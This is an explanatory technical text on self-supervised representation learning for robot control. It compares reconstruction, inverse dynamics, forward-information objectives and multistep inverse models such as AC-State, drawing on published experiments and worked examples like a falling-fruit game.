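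*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose between reconstruction and matching altered copies. It compares them in a linear model where some of the variation in the data is irrelevant to the later task. For both methods, the alterations used in training must resemble the irrelevant variation closely enough, and more data can't make up for it if they don't. Reconstruction needs less careful tailoring of the alterations when the irrelevant variation is weak, while matching copies needs less when it is strong. In the paper's image experiments, encoders trained to match copies withstood severe image corruption considerably better than masked autoencoders.

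By this reasoning, reconstruction suits a robot with a fixed camera and steady lighting. In a home where people walk past and sunlight moves across the table, most pixel changes may be unrelated to the mug.

### Rebuilding a scene in three dimensions

Some recent robot encoders are trained to rebuild more than colour. *Learning Structural Latent Points for Efficient Visual Representations in Robotic Manipulation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space that a depth camera can provide. The encoder reduces the cloud to a smaller set of points, each with a position and a list of features. A variational autoencoder (VAE) adds noise to the positions and features before the decoder restores the full cloud. The program then draws views of the scene from the restored cloud.

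The loss compares these views with the real ones in colour, in depth and in the features that another pretrained network computes for each image. A second loss compares the rebuilt points with the originals. A small object still covers few pixels, but an error in its distance now counts separately from an error in its colour. The designers also put more of their own judgement into the targets by including depth and another network's features.

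Policies that used the encoder, pretrained on scans of indoor rooms, succeeded in an average of 56% of runs across nine simulated tasks, compared with 49% without the VAE. On a second set of six tasks, the averages were 64% with the VAE and 59% without it. The VAE helped in these tasks, whereas it hurt in most of the Atari games where it made a difference. On a real arm, pretraining raised success from 76% to 84% for placing a mandarin, from 40% to 68% for lifting a bottle and from 28% to 36% for placing a coffee cup. A simpler point-cloud network also reached 36% on the cup task.

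Jiang and colleagues believe the noise helps because the features record the rough shape of a scene and ignore small variations. They acknowledge that it also limits precision, which could make the robot worse at tasks such as threading a needle.

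## Guessing the action between two images

Unlike reconstruction, inverse dynamics rewards features that help predict the action taken between two images, even if those features depend on only a few pixels. Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) used this task in *Learning to Poke by Poking* to teach a robot to push objects without demonstrations.

A Baxter robot poked objects in a wooden arena that held one to three at a time, from a set of 16. For each poke, its program chose a random point on an object, a random direction and a random length, then moved the robot's finger along that line. A camera took a picture before and after each poke. The robot could work around the clock and made more than 100,000 pokes in over 400 hours. A depth sensor kept it from poking empty space, but the network received only the colour images and the pokes.

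### Two models on one encoder

The encoder turned the image before the poke into features x and the image after it into features x′. An inverse model used both to predict probabilities for the poke's location (on a grid of 400 cells), its angle (in 36 steps) and its length (in 11 steps, one of which meant no poke). Probabilities suit this task better than a single estimate because different pokes can have the same result. The average of two pokes that would each move a bottle to the same place may not move it there.

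A forward model took x and the poke, and predicted x′. Agrawal and colleagues trained both models and the encoder together with the loss

L = L_inv + 0.1 · L_fwd

L_inv is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the inverse model assigned to the correct location, angle and length. L_fwd is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual x′.

Trained on its own, the forward model can reach zero error without useful features, because the encoder can output zeros for every image and the forward model can predict zeros. But the inverse model would then receive the same input for every poke, and if the pokes were spread evenly over all the options, its loss could not fall below ln 400 + ln 36 + ln 11, or about 12. The inverse loss therefore keeps the features informative, so the forward model can predict them instead of pixels.

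To test the robot, the researchers gave it a picture of the arena with one object moved to a new place. The inverse model took the current image as "before" and the goal image as "after", and the robot made the poke the model predicted. The robot then took a new image and repeated the process, for up to 10 pokes. The training images were always one poke apart, but the robot could push objects to goals much farther away. It succeeded with a bottle from the training set and with a red cup of unfamiliar shape, even with other objects nearby. Because it planned only one poke at a time, it could not steer an object around an obstacle and pushed both along together.

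Agrawal and colleagues also wrote a simple program that located the object in both images and poked it along the line between them. When the robot had one poke to move an object to a nearby goal, the learned models brought its angle closer to the target than the program did. This indicates that the features encoded something about the object's shape as well as its location. Over long distances, the joint model did about as well as the program and better than an inverse model trained alone. The benefit of the forward model may depend on the amount of training data. In a simulated version of the task, it helped with 10,000 or 20,000 examples but made no difference with 100,000. Even with the joint model, the researchers were not satisfied with the robot's control over an object's final angle.

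### Why the loss needs no image decoder

Researchers can also train an inverse model by itself. With e for the encoder and d for the prediction head, the usual loss is

L = average of ‖a − d(e(o), e(o′))‖²

over all recorded triples of an image o, an action a and the next image o′. For an arm that can move and turn its gripper in three dimensions and open and close it, a is only seven numbers. A small head can produce these from the features.

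In forward dynamics, the head receives e(o) and a, and must predict o′. A 120 by 120 color image contains 43,200 numbers, and the decoder has to reproduce the whole scene, including details irrelevant to later tasks. Shelhamer and colleagues argue that inverse dynamics may take less data and computation when there are far fewer possible actions than possible observations.

Forward prediction can also be too easy. *Learning Design and Construction with Varying-Sized Materials via Prioritized Memory Resets* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2022) trained a robot to design and build bridges from blocks. Its network received exact positions and sizes instead of images, and the robot moved at most one block per step, so most of the next state was a copy of the current one. Li and colleagues thought that predicting the next state might harm the features, so they added an inverse dynamics loss to the reinforcement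 learning instead. They report that this sped up training significantly.

### Nine sets of features on six datasets

In *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation*, Brandfonbrener, Nachum and Bruna (2023) compared inverse dynamics with other proxy tasks in simulation. They trained each encoder on demonstrations of many jobs, without giving it a label for the job shown. Then they froze the encoder and trained a small policy on its features to copy a few demonstrations of one job.

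| Dataset | Test job | Demonstrations for the proxy task | Demonstrations of the test job | Does the image reveal the job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | Move a point to a hidden goal | 1,000 | 2 | No |
| Pick and place | Carry a block to a hidden goal | 1,000 | 5 | No |
| Door | Lock a door, after training on opening, closing and unlocking | 1,000 | 10 | Yes |
| Kitchen | Do four chores in an unfamiliar combination | 450 | 10 | No |
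| Meta-World, in two versions | Five new jobs for a simulated arm, after training on 45 others | 10,000 | 10 | Yes |

A hidden goal is one that the demonstrator knows but the image does not show. The policy can still learn it because all the demonstrations of a test job share the same goal.

All the proxy tasks trained the same encoder, a small convolutional network with the spatial softmax that Finn and colleagues had used on the PR2 and an output of 64 features. Besides inverse dynamics, there were four:

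- *Behaviour cloning* predicted the action from the present image alone, with the loss ‖a − π(e(o))‖², where π is a small policy head.
- *Explicit forward dynamics* predicted the pixels of the next image.
- *Implicit forward dynamics* used a contrastive loss to match the present image and action with the next image.
- *Contrastive learning* matched altered copies of the same image, much as SimCLR does.

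The researchers compared these with two ready-made encoders, one trained on ImageNet's labels and the other, R3M, on videos of people's everyday activities. They also trained an encoder from scratch on the few demonstrations of the test job, using randomly cropped images. To estimate how well an ideal encoder might do, they trained policies on the simulator's exact state.

Averaged over the six datasets, inverse dynamics was the only method that consistently beat training from scratch. Its lead was largest when there were the fewest demonstrations of the test task, and its features improved most efficiently as data for the proxy task increased.

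The results for individual datasets are less clear. Inverse dynamics was well ahead on the point mass and slightly ahead on pick and place. In the kitchen, it was the only proxy task that kept up with training from scratch. On the door and both versions of Meta-World, many methods did about equally well and none did substantially better than training from scratch.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspected that the test jobs in these datasets differed too much from those used for the proxy task, so they added other demonstrations of the test jobs to the proxy data. On the four datasets with separate kinds of job (door, kitchen and both versions of Meta-World), inverse dynamics then matched the exact states on average. Behaviour cloning also overtook training from scratch, but forward dynamics and contrastive learning hardly benefited.

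The match with exact states somewhat overstates how well inverse dynamics did. The kitchen data contain random noise, and policies trained on exact states did worse there than policies trained on images, which lowers the average that inverse dynamics was compared with.

Some of the competing methods were also at a disadvantage. The researchers trained explicit forward dynamics without random cropping because the decoder struggled to reconstruct cropped images. To save computation, they also gave it half as many examples per training step. They tested R3M under harder conditions than in its original evaluation, with four kitchen chores in a row instead of one, smaller images, and no readings from the robot's joints.

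### What the features kept

The policy's errors in copying the demonstrations show how well the features support the choice of action. If the errors are large even on the training examples, the features probably fail to distinguish moments that need different actions. If the errors are small on those examples but large on new ones, the features contain the information, but in a form the policy can't generalise from.

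The inverse dynamics features gave the lowest overall errors of the pretrained features, and on new examples they did almost as well as the exact states. The forward dynamics features gave much larger errors even on the training examples. The ImageNet features gave very small errors on the training examples but very large ones on new examples. They distinguished the training moments from one another but were little help in choosing actions in new ones.

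Brandfonbrener and colleagues then trained probes to predict the exact state from each set of features. Probes on the inverse dynamics and behaviour cloning features did best. Probes on the forward dynamics features reached similar errors on their training examples but did much worse on new ones, which suggests that these features kept the state along with a lot of irrelevant detail. Probes on the contrastive features did badly even on their training examples. One likely reason is that recording exact positions does little to help an encoder match different crops, which is what it was trained to do.

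The two tests seem to give conflicting results for forward dynamics. Its features look aliased when a policy uses them to choose actions, but a probe can apparently recover the state from them. The probes used images from the proxy task's data, while the policies used demonstrations of the test jobs, which were often new to the encoder. The encoder may have separated familiar situations better than unfamiliar ones.

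In another comparison, small networks tried to predict each set of features from the others. Their predictions were most accurate from inverse dynamics features and least accurate from contrastive ones. To the researchers' surprise, behaviour cloning features were the hardest to predict. This suggests that behaviour cloning keeps some information that other tasks discard or make hard to extract, although its policies did worse on average than those trained on inverse dynamics features.

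### A cart on a track

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain their results with a simplified model in which every image corresponds to exactly one state s, and an action changes the state by a linear rule:

s′ = As + Ba + noise

The matrix A describes how the state changes by itself and B how the action changes it. Solving for the action gives

a = B⁺s′ − B⁺As − B⁺ · noise

where B⁺ is the pseudoinverse of B, a matrix that reverses the effect of B as far as possible. The action is then a simple linear function of the two states. They conclude that an encoder trained on inverse dynamics can recover the state, up to a linear transformation, as long as B⁺ doesn't amplify the noise too much.

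Suppose a cart moves along a straight track without noise, and its state s is its position. An action a moves it to s′ = s + a, so a = s′ − s. A cart that goes from 3 to 5 has moved by 2, and one that goes from 4 to 5 has moved by 1. If the encoder gave positions 3 and 4 the same features, the head would receive identical inputs in both cases, and its best prediction would be 1.5, which is off by 0.5 each time. Giving the two positions different features removes this error, so minimizing the loss trains the encoder to record the cart's position.

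Now suppose that experts always move the cart one unit towards a goal that the image doesn't show, and that the goal is equally likely to be to the left or right wherever the cart starts. In behaviour cloning, the network receives only the first image, and the correct action is −1 or +1 equally often. At every position, the prediction with the lowest mean squared error is the average, 0, which gives a loss of 1. An encoder that outputs zeros for all images therefore does as well as any other. In inverse dynamics, the network also receives the second image, which shows which way the cart moved, so the loss can fall to 0.

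The hidden goal *confounds* behaviour cloning, in the causal inference sense, because it affects what the expert does but is missing from the data. Consistent with this, inverse dynamics far outperformed behaviour cloning on the three datasets where the image didn't reveal the goal, and the gap largely disappeared on the other three.

The cart is an extreme case, and the researchers also call their own example extreme, in which the hidden job rotates every action by a random angle. A small change to the cart's goals makes behaviour cloning useful again. If the track runs from 0 to 10 and the goals are spread evenly along it, an expert at position 8 moves left 80% of the time. The best prediction at position 8 is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while at position 5 it is 0. An encoder trained by behaviour cloning therefore has to record the position, although the signal is weaker than in inverse dynamics.

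The model also explains why forward dynamics might need more data. Suppose each observation is a pair of numbers (x, f(x)) and the state is x. The encoder only has to copy the first number, but the decoder has to learn f, however complicated it is. Similarly, generating a camera image of a kitchen may be harder than locating the kettle in it.

As in the mug example, the loss doesn't reward the encoder for recording a laptop that the action doesn't affect, and researchers have proved that inverse dynamics can produce insufficient features. Even for the cart, a flexible head could predict the action without the full position. If every move is one unit left or right, the remainders when the two positions are divided by 3 are enough to identify the move. For example, a change from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 0 means a move to the right. The argument for recovering the full position assumes a linear head,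 but the heads in the experiments were small nonlinear networks.

### The 2021 study without a clear winner

Chen and colleagues, who had found no consistent large improvement from any proxy task in 2021, had tested inverse dynamics in two ways. They used it either to pretrain the encoder before behaviour cloning or as an extra loss during behaviour cloning. On five of their jobs, the average scores were as follows, with higher being better:

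| Job | Behaviour cloning on altered images | With inverse dynamics first | With inverse dynamics alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated running | 690 | 669 | 716 |
| Reaching with a simulated arm | 874 | 890 | 903 |
| Fruitbot, a video game, on new levels | 13.7 | 15.6 | 3.3 |
| Miner, a video game, on new levels | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Matching coloured regions | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

Pretraining made little difference in most of these cases. Adding the loss during imitation helped slightly in the two movement jobs but severely hurt performance in Fruitbot and region matching. Randomly altering the images during imitation usually had a larger effect than any proxy task, and raised the reaching score from 452 to 874. It hurt performance in a few jobs, including one where a simulated finger spins an object, in which the score fell from 940 to 730. The researchers believe that rotating the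 images caused this drop, because the right action depends on the finger's angle.

Chen and colleagues suggest that their proxy tasks mostly captured obvious visual differences between moments, while the correct action often depends on details. If an agent's heading changes by a few degrees, the correct action can switch from left to right, although the two images look nearly the same. When they plotted a VAE's features for the game CoinRun, moments with similar expected scores lay close together, but moments with the same action did not.

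They therefore speculated that such features might be better suited to learning a reward than to copying actions. They were cautious about this idea because of their experiments with GAIL, an imitation method in which a second network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the expert's. This network resembles a reward function, but pretraining it didn't help much. They note that it usually doesn't end up as a valid reward function, so the experiments didn't test the idea directly.

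Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons for the difference between the studies. Chen and colleagues had much more demonstration data for the final job, which leaves less for pretraining to add, and they used different environments, where the gap between the pretraining and test jobs was less controlled. In seven of the ten jobs, Chen and colleagues also used the same demonstrations for the proxy task and for imitation, so pretraining added no new images. In the point mass experiments, the encoder learned from 1,000 demonstrations and the policy from two.

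The studies also treated the encoder differently. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned it, which may have hidden differences between the proxy tasks, while Brandfonbrener and colleagues froze it. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* shows that this choice can have a large effect. Freezing a DINOv2 encoder lowered success on a set of simulated tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, about the same as the 78.1% for an encoder trained from random weights.

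Inverse dynamics probably beat training from scratch in the 2023 study because of the amount of data, since its advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce. Freezing does not explain the result. It put inverse dynamics at a disadvantage, because only the encoder trained from scratch could adapt to the test job.

### From expert demonstrations to random movement

All the data in the 2023 study came from simulators, and the demonstrations came from people or programs that could already do the tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues left lower-quality data and real scenes to later work.

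Fan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion*, applied inverse dynamics to walking robots without using experts. Their network received only the robot's recent actions and readings from its own sensors, with no images. From these it estimated the action that would produce a given change in the readings. It needed the history because a single reading doesn't show what the ground is like or which feet are touching it.

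The training data came from rewarding a simulated robot for reaching situations in which several inverse models, trained at the same time, disagreed. This produced 7 million examples for each of three robots, two four-legged and one humanoid. The central part of the trained model was then placed inside the networks used for reinforcement learning, and all the weights continued to train.

Over nine simulated tasks, such as walking, climbing and jumping, the pretrained networks needed 36.2% fewer training rounds to reach a set level of performance than the same networks with random starting weights, and their final performance was 4.3% higher. Part of the gain made up for the networks' less efficient design, since an ordinary network about a quarter of the size, with no pretraining, needed 9.5% fewer rounds than the larger one with random weights. The pretrained networks still learned much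 faster than the ordinary network on average, but the ordinary network learned faster in two tasks, jumping and walking with the humanoid.

The inverse model's typical error was 40 to 50% of the size of the commanded movement. Shelhamer and colleagues also saw low accuracy on Atari games, where the network identified 17.5 to 34.9% of actions correctly, compared with 5.6 to 16.7% for guessing. A proxy task can therefore be useful even when the network does it badly. However, on the two tasks where Fan and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining data, using 70,000 examples or fewer gave worse results than random starting weights.

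Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do*, tested inverse dynamics on images from a real arm that moved at random. An operator first guided the arm around its workspace to record safe positions. A program then joined randomly chosen positions into paths, and lowered the arm if it stayed high above the table for too long, so that it would push and knock objects. A person rearranged the objects about every half hour. This produced 30 hours of recordings of the arm moving with no particular task.

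Shi and colleagues trained a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, to guess the action between two images. They then replaced the second image with a written instruction and trained the model on 200 demonstrations for each of two jobs. They compared it with a model of the same design trained only on those demonstrations, and with NORA, a model pretrained on about a million demonstrations with instructions.

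| Job and conditions | Demonstrations only | Random movement first | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot onto a plate, usual conditions | 20% | 40% | 65% |
| Carrot onto a plate, average of five conditions | 9% | 28% | 36% |
| Pumpkin to the left, usual conditions | 55% | 75% | 85% |
| Pumpkin to the left, average of five conditions | 21% | 61% | 56% |

The other four conditions changed the starting position, the tabletop, the camera angle or the objects nearby. When the camera angle changed, the model pretrained on random movement succeeded in 15% of runs with the carrot and 25% with the pumpkin, while the other two models never succeeded.

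For the simulation tests, the researchers pretrained the model on 20,000 demonstrations of unrelated jobs. The arm then grasped the right object in 45.8% of runs, compared with 31.8% without pretraining, and completed the whole job in 20.8%, compared with 14.5%. However, the pretrained model never got the carrot onto the plate, while the model without pretraining did so in 8% of runs.

These results show that inverse dynamics can use recordings made without an expert, but they provide less evidence about its features than the 2023 comparison does. The main experiments included no other proxy task trained on the same recordings. Shi and colleagues also kept the part of the network that outputs actions, so some of the gain may come from that part rather than from better features. Their method requires a record of the robot's commands, although *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward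 and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (2026) describes an inverse model that learns from video without those commands.

Shi and colleagues also examined the failures on the real arm. In about a quarter of them, the arm reached for the right object but slipped or misjudged the distance. In the rest, it typically either moved smoothly but did the wrong thing, such as grasping a different object from the one in the instruction, or stopped following the instruction and froze or repeated itself. The random movements used for training had shown the model many ways to move the arm, but not what a person might want it to do.

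## What guessing the action leaves out: the falling-fruit game

In the video game catcher, a piece of fruit falls from the top of the screen and the player moves a paddle left or right to catch it. An encoder trained on inverse dynamics can ignore the fruit, because the paddle's position in two successive images is enough to show which way it moved. But a player must see the fruit to play well. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used this game to test a mathematical result about which proxy tasks guarantee useful features.

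### When features are sufficient

Whether features are sufficient depends on the reward, so Rakelly and colleagues define sufficiency for a set of reward functions. The features must keep every distinction needed to act optimally under any reward in the set, such as the colour of a traffic light for a self-driving car.

They mostly use a stricter definition. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. If two states s₁ and s₂ have the same features, then

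Q(s₁, a) = Q(s₂, a)

must hold for every action a and every reward function in the set. The stricter version is useful because features can be good enough to express the best policy while reinforcement learning on those features still fails to find it.

They call a proxy task sufficient only if every encoder that achieves the best possible score on it produces sufficient features. One encoder that achieves that score but produces insufficient features is enough to show that the task is not sufficient.

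### Three kinds of information

The result is about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty, or entropy, is written H and measured in bits. Three equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The mutual information of X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If Y reveals X completely, the mutual information is H(X), and if Y is unrelated to X, it is zero.

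With Z for the present features, A for the action and Z′ for the later features, Rakelly and colleagues compared three quantities that a proxy task can maximise:

- *Forward information*, I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A), is high when the features vary a lot and the present features and the action together predict the next ones.
- *State-only information*, I(Z′; Z) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z), leaves out the action. Contrastive methods that match an image with a later one maximise something close to it.
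- *Inverse information*, I(A; Z′ | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′), is high when the change in the features reveals the action. If the robot acts at random, the features can't affect the first term, so lowering the inverse dynamics loss is the same as raising this quantity.

### A game with nine scenes

A three-column version of the game shows how these quantities differ. The paddle and the fruit each occupy one column. At each step the paddle moves left, moves right or stays, with equal probability. If it leaves the screen on one side it comes back on the other, so it can reach any column in one move. The fruit stays in its column as it falls. Its height doesn't matter here, so there are nine possible scenes, all equally likely.

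| What the features record | Different codes | Forward information | State-only information | Inverse information | Fruit the best policy catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Paddle's column | 3 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 33% |
| Fruit's column | 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 | 33% |
| Fruit's column relative to the paddle | 3 | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 | 100% |
| Both columns | 9 | 3.17 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 100% |

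Three codes, one for each paddle position, are enough to identify every action. Adding the fruit to the features doesn't raise the inverse information, but a policy without information about the fruit catches only one in three. State-only information is already at its maximum when the features record only the fruit, because the paddle's next column depends entirely on the random move. Of the three measures, only forward information needs all nine codes to reach its maximum.

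Features that record the fruit's position relative to the paddle also reach the maximum inverse information, and they allow the policy to catch every fruit. So training on inverse dynamics can produce good features for this game, but the loss is equally low for features that record only the paddle.

### Why only forward information gives a guarantee

Rakelly and colleagues assume ideal conditions, in which the training data include every state and the networks learn every probability exactly. If a proxy task can produce insufficient features even then, more realistic conditions won't remove the problem.

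The proof that forward information is sufficient is by contradiction. Features that record the entire state S would reach the maximum, so any other features that reach it must predict as much about the next state as S does. Suppose such features leave out a fact about the present that would help predict future rewards. Rewards depend only on the states the agent reaches, so that fact can affect them only through the next state. It would then also help predict the next state, so the features would predict less about it than S does, which is a contradiction. Two states with the same features must therefore have the same expected future reward for every action.

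Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample for state-only information has four states and two equally likely actions. From s₀ and s₃, the agent moves to s₁ or s₂, and from there back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward, and reaching it takes a different action from s₀ than from s₃. With separate features for all four states, the information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If the encoder merges s₀ and s₃, the information is still 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit. But the policy must then choose actions the same way in both states, so it earns 0.5 instead of 1.0.

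In the counterexample for inverse information, one action leads to a reward from s₀ and the other leads to a reward from s₁. The encoder can merge s₀ and s₁ because the next state still reveals which action the agent took. The best policy on these features again earns 0.5 instead of 1.0. Training the features to predict the present reward as well doesn't help if s₀ and s₁ have the same reward. In catcher, for example, the reward arrives only when the fruit lands, so while the fruit is falling, the reward is the same whether it is on the left or the right.

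The guarantee for forward information covers rewards that depend only on the state, but not always those that also depend on the action. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random at each step, and the agent earns a reward for pressing the button of the same colour. The lamp's present colour doesn't help predict the next state, so the features can leave it out, even though the agent needs it to choose the right button.

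### The game with camera-like images

Rakelly and colleagues then tested whether these failures occur in practice. They recorded 50,000 steps of catcher with a paddle that moved at random, which was enough to cover all the states and catch some fruit. For each kind of information, they trained an encoder on 64-by-64-pixel images, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train a policy on its features.

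With the inverse dynamics encoder, the policy learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. A probe for the fruit's position made large errors, so the encoder had lost most of that information. Training the encoder on recordings of an expert player instead of random movement didn't solve the problem. An expert moves towards the fruit, but the model can still work out the move from the two images without using the fruit's position.

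In a second version of the game, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action sets whether the gripper is open at the next step, so when actions are random, the current image doesn't predict it. A probe on the state-only features detected whether the gripper was open at about chance accuracy. A policy trained on them could do little better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Forward information gave useful features in both games, and policies trained on those features did at least as well as policies trained directly on the images.

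The differences grew when the researchers added ten coloured circles to the background and moved them to new random places at every step. The inverse dynamics features now failed in both games. Policies trained directly on the images also did poorly, so these games needed some form of feature learning.

The result for inverse dynamics is less surprising given that Rakelly and colleagues penalised the amount of information in the features. They added the penalty because an encoder that preserves the whole image also reaches the maximum inverse information, and they made it as strong as they could without making the action predictions worse. The experiment therefore shows what inverse dynamics allows an encoder to discard when pushed to discard information. Without the penalty, an encoder may keep more of the fruit, just as the networks trained to name shapes kept some information about colour.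 The state-only encoder discarded the gripper without any such penalty.

This may also help explain why inverse dynamics did so well on demonstrations of kitchen chores and block moving. In those jobs the arm itself moves most of the objects that matter, so their positions help identify its actions.

Rakelly and colleagues also trained networks to predict the values Q directly from each set of features. The prediction errors were about the same for sufficient and insufficient features, but policies based on the insufficient ones played worse. The researchers suggest that small errors in a few states were enough to change the policy's behaviour.

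### When ignoring the rest is the purpose

For some researchers, discarding what the robot can't affect is the main attraction of inverse dynamics. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used it to help agents explore when rewards are rare. Their agent earned a bonus for situations in which it predicted the result of its action badly:

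bonus = (η/2) · ‖ẑ′ − z′‖²

Here z′ is the next moment's features, ẑ′ is the agent's prediction of them and η is a constant. If the agent had to predict pixels instead, it could collect bonuses forever by watching leaves move in the wind, since it would never learn to predict their motion. Pathak and colleagues therefore used features learned through inverse dynamics, a task that doesn't require information about the leaves.

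They tested this in a 3D maze based on the game Doom, where the agent was rewarded only for finding a vest about 270 steps away. An agent without curiosity never found it, while agents with either kind of curiosity learned to find it. When random noise covered 40% of the image, the pixel-based agent did much worse, but the one with inverse dynamics features still scored perfectly. When the vest was about 350 steps away, the agent with inverse dynamics features succeeded in 66% of training runs, and the other two never did. In its summary of earlier research, the 2025 paper *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning* still describes inverse dynamics features as the best option for curiosity.

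These results don't contradict those from catcher, because the two systems used the features differently. The Doom agent's policy had its own encoder, which received the whole image. The inverse dynamics features only determined which situations earned a bonus, so the policy could still learn to respond to something those features ignored. In catcher, the policy received only the frozen features.

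Pathak and colleagues distinguished things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as a vehicle with another driver), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as the leaves). They wanted features for curiosity to record the first two groups and leave out the third. But the inverse dynamics loss rewards the encoder for recording the vehicle only when doing so helps identify the agent's action.

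### Looking more than one step ahead

Inverse dynamics can also discard things that the agent does control. For example, even if the cart on the track can also stay put, the remainder when its position is divided by 3 is enough to identify each action, so an encoder can merge positions 1 and 4.

Predicting the first action from images several steps apart removes this ambiguity. If a cart starts at position 1 and is at position 4 three steps later, its first move must have been to the right. If it is back at position 1, the first move could have been any of the three moves. An encoder that gives both end positions the same features therefore makes the prediction less accurate.

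*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) presents a method of this kind with a mathematical guarantee. It divides the state into an endogenous part, which the agent can affect, and an exogenous part, which changes by itself and doesn't affect the endogenous part. For someone walking past a pond, the endogenous state is their position on the path, and the exogenous state includes the ducks, the ripples and the light. A contrastive method may create a separate state for every arrangement of the ducks, which makes exploration very slow.

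The PPE algorithm builds up sequences of actions, called paths. At each step it extends every path it has kept by every possible action, follows these longer paths many times and records the final images. It then trains a classifier to predict from an image which path led there. If the classifier always gives two paths nearly the same probability, they lead to the same endogenous state, and PPE keeps only one. The number of runs it needs depends on the number of endogenous states and not directly on how many ways the ducks can be arranged.

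Efroni and colleagues tested PPE on a simulated combination lock with ten possible actions at each step. It solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, while a similar method based on one-step inverse dynamics solved none of them.

Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, turned the idea into a proxy task for ordinary neural networks, called AC-State. For images x at times t and t + k, the loss is

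L = −log P(aₜ | e(xₜ), e(xₜ₊ₖ), k)

where e is the encoder, aₜ is the first action and k varies at random up to a chosen limit. Among the encoders that make this loss as low as possible, the method looks for the one that uses the fewest codes.

Researchers tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions while surrounded by a television, flashing lights, toy birds and people walking past. After six hours and 14,000 images, AC-State had separated the nine positions perfectly. One-step inverse dynamics merged three positions across the middle row, as the theory predicted, and an autoencoder merged positions that looked alike. A decoder trained to draw the scene from AC-State's features drew the arm correctly but left the television blank.

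### What the guarantees assume

Both guarantees require the number of endogenous states to be finite and the results of the agent's actions to be almost entirely predictable. For PPE, the probabilities of those results may differ from fully predictable ones by at most 1/(4SH), where S is the number of endogenous states and H is the number of steps. With 100 states and 10 steps, that limit is 0.00025.

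AC-State assumes that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other, which excludes accidents that can't be undone, such as breaking a mug. It also assumes that the data cover all the endogenous states and that the actions in the data don't depend on the exogenous part. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions exclude continuous control and make problems with many joints or several objects impractical.

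The most important assumption for the falling fruit is that the reward doesn't depend on the exogenous state, in which case AC-State's features are sufficient. But the fruit falls the same way whatever the paddle does, so it is exogenous, and AC-State is designed to remove it. PPE can handle rewards that depend on the exogenous state because it also produces a set of paths that reach every endogenous state. Another algorithm can use these paths to explore and then learn a policy from the full images rather than the reduced features.

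Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024), in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, found two errors in the theory behind AC-State. Lamb and colleagues had claimed that comparing images up to D steps apart was enough, where D is the largest number of steps the agent needs to get from one endogenous state to another by the shortest route. Levine and colleagues proved that the method may need to compare images up to 2D² + D steps apart, which is 210 steps when D is 10.

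In environments that repeat in a fixed cycle, increasing the number of steps may never be enough. Suppose an agent at a junction turns left or right, passes through two rooms on that side and returns to the junction on the third step, whatever it does in the rooms. To identify the agent's first action, AC-State only needs features that show which side the agent is on. It can therefore give both rooms on a side the same features, which then don't show whether the next step leads to another room or back to the junction.

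Levine and colleagues fixed this by adding a second loss that trains the network to predict the next code from the present code and the action. In a maze with a repeating rhythm, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs, compared with 19 of 20 for the corrected method. In the original maze, both succeeded in all 20. Levine and colleagues describe the failures as edge cases in some sense, since the original claim about D holds if the agent can stay put in even one state. Their correction also doesn't require the network to represent the falling fruit, because the network only has to predict its own codes, and these can leave the fruit out.

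### Controllable and relevant

The disagreement is largely about which rewards the features have to support. Inverse methods keep what the robot controls, which is enough for many jobs. But a person may also care about things the robot should leave alone. In the mug example, the user wants the arm to keep the mug away from the laptop. If the arm sometimes bumps into the laptop in the recordings, the laptop's position helps predict the results of the arm's actions, so multi-step training encourages the features to include it. If the arm has always avoided the laptop, the features may leave it out, like the television in the background. Recordings of careful behavior could therefore produce features that are worse at representing what the user cares about.

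Forward information would keep the laptop as long as its position varied between recordings, but it would also keep everything else that is predictable. In one of Lamb and colleagues' experiments, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent, and the learner controlled only one of the agents. If each agent had 50 possible positions, recording only the controlled agent's position would take 50 codes, while recording all nine would take 50⁹, or about 2 quadrillion. A neural network doesn't have to list these combinations, but it still has to represent nine positions when one would be enough.

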